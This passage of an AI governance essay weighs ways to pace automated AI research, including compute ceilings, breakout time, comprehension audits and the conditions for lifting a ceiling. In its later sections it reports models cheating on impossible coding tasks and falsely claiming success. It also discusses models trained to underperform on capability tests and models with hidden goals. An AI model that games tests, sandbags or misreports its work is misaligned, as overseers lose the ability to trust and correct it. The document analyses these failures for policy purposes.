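By the first threshold, companies should understand how their AI systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. By the second, they should quickly report new catastrophic risks to their governments and be able to protect their software from the most capable thieves. The workshop participants call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing one wouldn't trigger a stop.

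The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes an if-then rule that would shift resources away from risky research when thresholds are crossed, but it leaves the government to set those thresholds. Progress under this rule might still be much faster than today. IFP admits that it doesn't know which research activities to slow down or how long governments would have to decide. It wants the government to start preparing now, for example by building a data centre that inspectors can fully verify.

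The AI Futures Project is clearer about when to act. It is confident that governments should slow development aggressively at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. This threshold resembles the first one from the workshop but is much harder to reach.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
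| Forethought | Three years' software progress in 18 months, or a strong result on AI research tasks | Pause unless protections are in place |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, first threshold | Losing AI agents would hurt more than losing half the technical staff | Understanding of AI systems and detection of misused computing |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, second threshold | AI can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year | Reports to government and strong security |
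| IFP | Thresholds that the government has yet to set | Incentives to move resources elsewhere |
| AI Futures Project | Roughly when AI automates coding | Limits on computing, model use or risk |

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 contains no trigger. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter calls only for the ability to choose the pace, not for a stop or a pause.

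More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies eventually signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, comes closer to a ceiling. In it, OpenAI predicts that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world will have to control the pace, but doesn't specify how large a speedup would make that necessary.

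### Breakout time

Governments could also base a ceiling on *breakout time*, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted technology to a dangerous system. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The countries that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that they would have time to react if Iran broke the rules. For AI, the ceiling would be the highest capability that still left enough time for inspectors to notice a breakout and governments to respond before it succeeded.

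Suppose a dangerous system needs 100 times the effective compute of the best permitted model. A team breaks the agreement and gathers enough chips for a training run ten times larger than the cap, so it needs another tenfold gain from software. If software efficiency triples each year, that gain takes about 25 months. If the team can use a permitted model that makes its research three times as fast, the gain takes a little over eight months. The permitted model has then cut the warning time by two thirds, even though the dangerous system still needs the same effective compute.

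Governments could get some of this time back by controlling chips more tightly. If the team could only do a run twice as large as the cap, it would need a fiftyfold gain from software, which would take about 14 months even with the threefold speedup. Scher and colleagues think that getting rid of existing AI chips and the industry that makes them could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they would keep the chips so that people can still use today's AI. Governments could also delete the files of the strongest models, though this wouldn't affect models that companies had already released openly.

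A breakout rule doesn't require anyone to wait for research to speed up. It also explains why skill at AI research threatens an agreement that people might break more than most other skills do. But the factor of 100 in the example is invented, and given MIRI's admission about compute, nobody can replace it with a reliable number. A cautious agreement might aim for three years, so that an estimate three times too long would still leave one year.

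### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule based on what a company's staff understand. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and studies the code and records without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence, where they have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

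For each important part, at least one person who understood it when the company approved the work has to understand it still. The group doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings, since nobody in the industry can. If the group fails, work on that contribution stops, along with the release of anything that depends on it, until the staff have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release systems, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

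A small number of random audits is enough to detect a widespread problem. If staff would fail a quarter of audits, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Auditors could improve their odds by choosing work that people seem to have reviewed carelessly.

These audits would be a good addition to a gate review because they have a clear result, don't require a prediction, and could be done in weeks. They would also limit the speed of research somewhat, because a company couldn't safely let AI produce research faster than its staff could learn it.

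The audits can't replace a ceiling. A team that understood a method that makes AI progress five times as fast would pass, and a small company with bad documentation might fail while making hardly any progress. The audits deal with loss of human oversight, which is a serious danger, but governments would need something else to deal with speed.

### Telling AI research from other programming

Any limit on using a model for AI research requires someone to define AI research. Writing the code that trains a language model obviously counts. Code that makes a chip multiply matrices faster is harder to classify, because the same code could serve weather forecasting or AI training. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference with some practice. Scher and colleagues are less sure that anyone can monitor models well while they run, and they expect it to get harder as models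 improve.

Checking every customer would produce many mistakes. If 1% of a million daily programming sessions were AI research, a monitor that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would report 9,500 real cases and 9,900 innocent ones each day. People would have to sort through them, and someone who wanted to hide AI research could split it into pieces that looked harmless.

Concentrating on frontier developers would be easier. Most programming at these companies relates to AI, so an agreement could ban all internal use of a model at the ceiling except for a short list of tasks, such as testing it. This would stop some harmless work, but auditors would only have to judge the exceptions.

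The company could get around the ban by paying an outside firm to run the model and send back training data or research results. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do. Smaller AI developers would still be among those customers, so governments would have to apply the ban to these developers too, at least those with enough chips to matter.

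Safety research is the hardest exception to write. Researchers need capable models to study how capable models fail, and a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. The project would allow such exceptions only if they didn't make the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Publishing the results helps, but the parties to an international agreement would not want dangerous improvements in training methods published.

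### Reasons to hide the truth

A company would trigger the restrictions by reporting a dangerous speedup, so it has a reason not to find one. It could train its model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by searching the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

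Limits on computing are harder to cheat than tests of ability. Auditors only have to check where the computing went, and an official bribed to ignore a violation would be ignoring something fairly clear-cut, whereas a biased official estimating risk can always claim to have made an honest judgement. The project thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might even be enough to verify how a company divides its computing.

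Whistleblowers become less reliable as AI automates research, which is the situation a ceiling is designed for. A research programme that needs 500 people is hard to keep secret because any of them might talk. If AI does nearly all the work, the company might need only a few trusted people. Inspectors should therefore have direct access to computing records and logs before research becomes that automated.

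Governments may also want to hide what their companies can do. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval on site for each monitored training run, so neither government can clear its own companies alone. A ceiling could apply the same rule to gate reviews. But a country that expected the other side to hide its progress would still have little reason to disclose its own.

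### Where to put a warning line

A warning line must be far enough below the ceiling that reviewers can notice a model has crossed it and act in time. Davidson proposes setting it at a twofold acceleration of software progress, with threefold as the danger level. Acceleration is averaged over 18 months, so if progress is still speeding up, the pace at the end of the period is well above the average and the margin is smaller than it appears.

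The next table shows the true pace when each version of the test is first met, even if the company measures perfectly. It assumes that the acceleration factor rises smoothly.

| Time for the acceleration factor to double | True pace when the 18-month test is met | True pace when the six-month test is met | Time left before threefold, using the six-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.6x | 2.2x | 11 months |
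| 12 months | 3.2x | 2.4x | 4 months |
| 6 months | 4.6x | 2.8x | 3 weeks |

If the acceleration factor doubles every year, a company that waits for the 18-month test has already passed the danger level. The six-month version gives four months' warning, but measuring every two months could use up half of that time. The six-month version also requires the company to be nearly certain that AI is the cause, which takes time to establish.

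Anthropic may already have reached the threshold for this warning. The rough calculation from METR's data in the last section suggested that the company's software had been improving about 2.8 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A year at that pace plus six months at the earlier pace comes to about 3.3 years of progress in 18 months. The calculation uses a different baseline from Davidson's, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic reached the threshold. But the first outside estimate came more than a year after the speedup began.

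With a delay that long, measured acceleration can't provide the warning. If the acceleration factor doubles every year and a reading takes a year to confirm, the warning line has to be at half the ceiling. For a twofold ceiling, that is a factor of one, or no acceleration, so reviewers would have to issue the warning before any had occurred.

The line should therefore depend mainly on what a model can do, or how much research it already does, with measured acceleration as a backup. In a stepwise scheme, it also has to be low enough that one more compute step can't take a model over the ceiling. In the benchmark data from Ho, Denain and colleagues described earlier, a fourfold increase in compute adds roughly 0.2 units of capability. Software progress at its normal pace would add about 0.2 more over three months of training and six months of review. The line would have to be at least 0.4 units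 below the ceiling, or about ten months of ordinary frontier progress. If software progress had doubled in speed, the gap would have to be nearer 15 months.

These figures use a general scale of capability, and skill at AI research could rise faster than other skills, so they are better treated as a minimum. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for its Automated Coder milestone. If governments put the ceiling there, a warning line a year earlier would fall between 2026 and 2029. If the earliest forecast is right, the time to act on a warning has already begun.

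## A fixed ceiling or a line that can be passed with safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI research automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company says it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A fixed ceiling with the same wording would have ended compute increases then. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is conditional, so the company's work can continue.

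METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A ceiling at that level might therefore have stopped development while both organisations thought the danger was low. Supporters of a ceiling would argue that this is the right time to stop, because waiting until the risk is high may leave no time to act, but they would still have to specify what should allow development to resume.

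### Three views on when to continue

Scher and colleagues would keep the stop in place until developers can build superintelligence safely. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and argue that nobody knows how to *align* such a system, that is, how to make it reliably pursue what people want. In their view, no developer could offer a good enough safety argument today.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants to stop outright. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 doesn't help much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then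 he would go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he thinks developers can build it safely. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints he proposes instead. A model that reached a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants regulators to be able to block training when a model's protections don't match its abilities.

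Others want to use automated researchers to solve the safety problems first. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this a leading proposal and outline a version inspired by plans from Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. In that version, developers would check that today's model isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, use copies of it to work out how to align the next model, and then repeat the process with that model. IFP's if-then rule has a similar aim, since some of the resources it redirects would go into making further automation safe.

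### The best argument against a ceiling

A ceiling might block the research needed to lift it. A model that can speed up AI research could presumably also help find out why models deceive people and how to prevent it. Without that help, human researchers might take decades to do the same work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each one for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

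The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. It combined three to five tests, and a method had to improve the model's result on every one to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

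Chen and colleagues, two of whom have Anthropic affiliations, don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. The people submitted their ideas without seeing how the ideas performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the agents' advantage is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the test scores were noisy, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so some of the ideas may only have needed debugging. The agents' clearest advantage was cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

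Another of their experiments is closer to what a stepwise scheme would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten misbehaviours, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore help to align a stronger one, at least when the difference is small. These two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of normal progress, but a fourfold compute step could leave a much larger gap.

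### Problems that are hard to score

The study covered only known problems with automatic tests. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard for people to supervise. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would also get a good score.

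Safety research may also benefit less from automation than capability research does. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much those prove. Experts disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

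Suppose AI can instantly do 90% of the work in capability research but only 60% in safety research. By the formula used earlier for researchers' productivity, capability work becomes ten times as fast and safety work 2.5 times as fast. If each had six years of work left at human speed, capability research would finish in about seven months and safety research in almost two and a half years. These shares are invented, and neither group measured the real ones. But if the real shares are similar, automated safety research is most useful when something is holding capability research back.

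### Keeping the two kinds of research apart

An agreement could bar training runs above a fixed compute ceiling and still let researchers use the model that reached the ceiling for automated safety research. They would lose only the help of a more capable successor. That loss could be serious if the hardest safety problems require such a model, but it would be much smaller than losing all automated safety research.

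But the same agents can do both safety research and capabilities research. If someone replaced the deception tests in Chen's experiment with coding tests, the agents could use much the same software to search for ways to make a model more capable. Inspectors would have to enforce the division of labour, and they would need access to logs and computing records, as they would for any limit on research use.

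Anthropic is trying a small version of this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Mynavi News reports that models the company has cleared for internal use can still do safety and security research during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend it.

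Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The waits postponed superintelligence by only about four months and 37 days respectively, because companies kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two whose value Amodei had written about. The exact figures depend on one speculative forecast, but the explanation is convincing. A short wait is useful for examining a new model and gives safety researchers a brief head start, but it can't replace a ceiling.

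### What a case for lifting the ceiling would need

The stop that Scher and colleagues want is also conditional, since it would end once superintelligence could be built safely. The practical difference arises when the evidence is unclear, because a ceiling would stay in place while a company applying its own conditional threshold might continue. Governments could write the conditions for lifting a ceiling into the agreement, so that nobody has to invent them later under pressure to restart.

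Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, with their three arguments about outside attackers, insiders and the models' own goals, are a useful draft.

Security against theft matters more for this capability than for most, because a thief would get an automated research team. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It would base the requirement on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside one wouldn't have to treat each other as threats. That seems optimistic for an international agreement, since a member could steal a model and then leave.

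Protection against insiders has to cover secret changes to the model as well as internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions than public products. Anthropic suggests dividing up access and monitoring its use. Reviewers could test these protections, and the ones against theft, by hiring people to try to defeat them. A successful attack would show that the case for lifting the ceiling was wrong, but the case could still be wrong if the attack failed.

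The argument about goals is the hardest to make. A developer would have to show that it hadn't trained dangerous goals into its models, even by accident, or give some other reason why the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to take some combination of code review, restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company also warned that faster development could outpace its safety work.

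### When the models supply the evidence

By the time reviewers consider lifting the ceiling, models may have written much of the case for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this case could be badly wrong even if no model intended to mislead anyone. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Current models already give reasons for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

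More studies don't necessarily help. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals. They then read ten studies, each of which would miss such goals half the time, and none finds any. If the studies are independent and never raise false alarms, the probability falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them all miss such goals, it falls only to about 2.5%, which is about a hundred times higher. Studies written by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

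Chen's experiment had sensible precautions. Agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and made the final judgement on suspected cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

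Bowkis and colleagues suggest research that could become part of the conditions for lifting a ceiling. Testers would hide errors in a set of research papers and count how many the reviewers found with AI help. If the reviewers missed 40 of 100 planted errors, that would be a good reason to keep the ceiling. Finding all 100 would be less conclusive, because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Researchers would also have agents work on problems whose answers people already know but the agents don't. To make the evidence easier to check, an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new and highly informative results.

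### How a compute limit loosens

Suppose reviewers find that the model trained with 1.6×10^26 FLOP has reached the ceiling, and the compute cap stays at that level. If software efficiency continues to triple each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years. Developers could then stay under the cap and train a model that would have taken 4.3×10^27 FLOP at the start, well beyond the step that the reviewers refused.

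To keep permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by the gain in software efficiency. The table shows the result after three years. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of how quickly H100 chips can train a model.

| Yearly software gain | Cap needed after three years | H100s needed to exceed it secretly in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.7×10^25 FLOP | About 3,000 |
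| 3-fold | 5.9×10^24 FLOP | About 380 |
| 6-fold | 7.4×10^23 FLOP | About 47 |

At first, a secret run above the cap would need more than 10,000 H100s. Each reduction in the cap makes violations easier to hide, so a falling cap eventually becomes hard to enforce. Slowing research is therefore at least as important as lowering the cap. MIRI's approved list of training techniques would help by keeping legal projects from using later discoveries, though people could still use those discoveries on hidden chips. MIRI also warns that checking compliance with the research ban would become harder if AI systems that can do research spread widely.

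### States outside the agreement, and the price of waiting

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and use sanctions and export controls against those that refused. As a last resort, it would disrupt dangerous projects. Enforcement would get harder each year as software improved, since a country with too few chips for a dangerous model when the agreement began might have enough three years later.

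Lifland accepts that China might refuse a deal, so his plan includes slow development as a fallback. Amodei cites the danger from authoritarian states as a reason not to stop at all. But a ceiling that China also agreed to would answer much of his objection, provided inspectors could verify compliance.

Waiting also harms people by delaying the benefits of better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP adds faster economic growth and new technologies to these benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. They would keep today's models in use, so the only capabilities given up would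 be those of better models.

Suppose a year's delay postponed cures that would have saved ten million lives that year. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.125 percentage points. That reduction is small if the risk is near the 10% that Scher and colleagues discuss, but too large to expect if the risk is already tiny.

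The calculation also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which depends on how people use the time. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen safeguards, including better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is good progress for a short delay, but nobody can count the remaining alignment problems in the same way, and Lifland expects them to take many years to solve.
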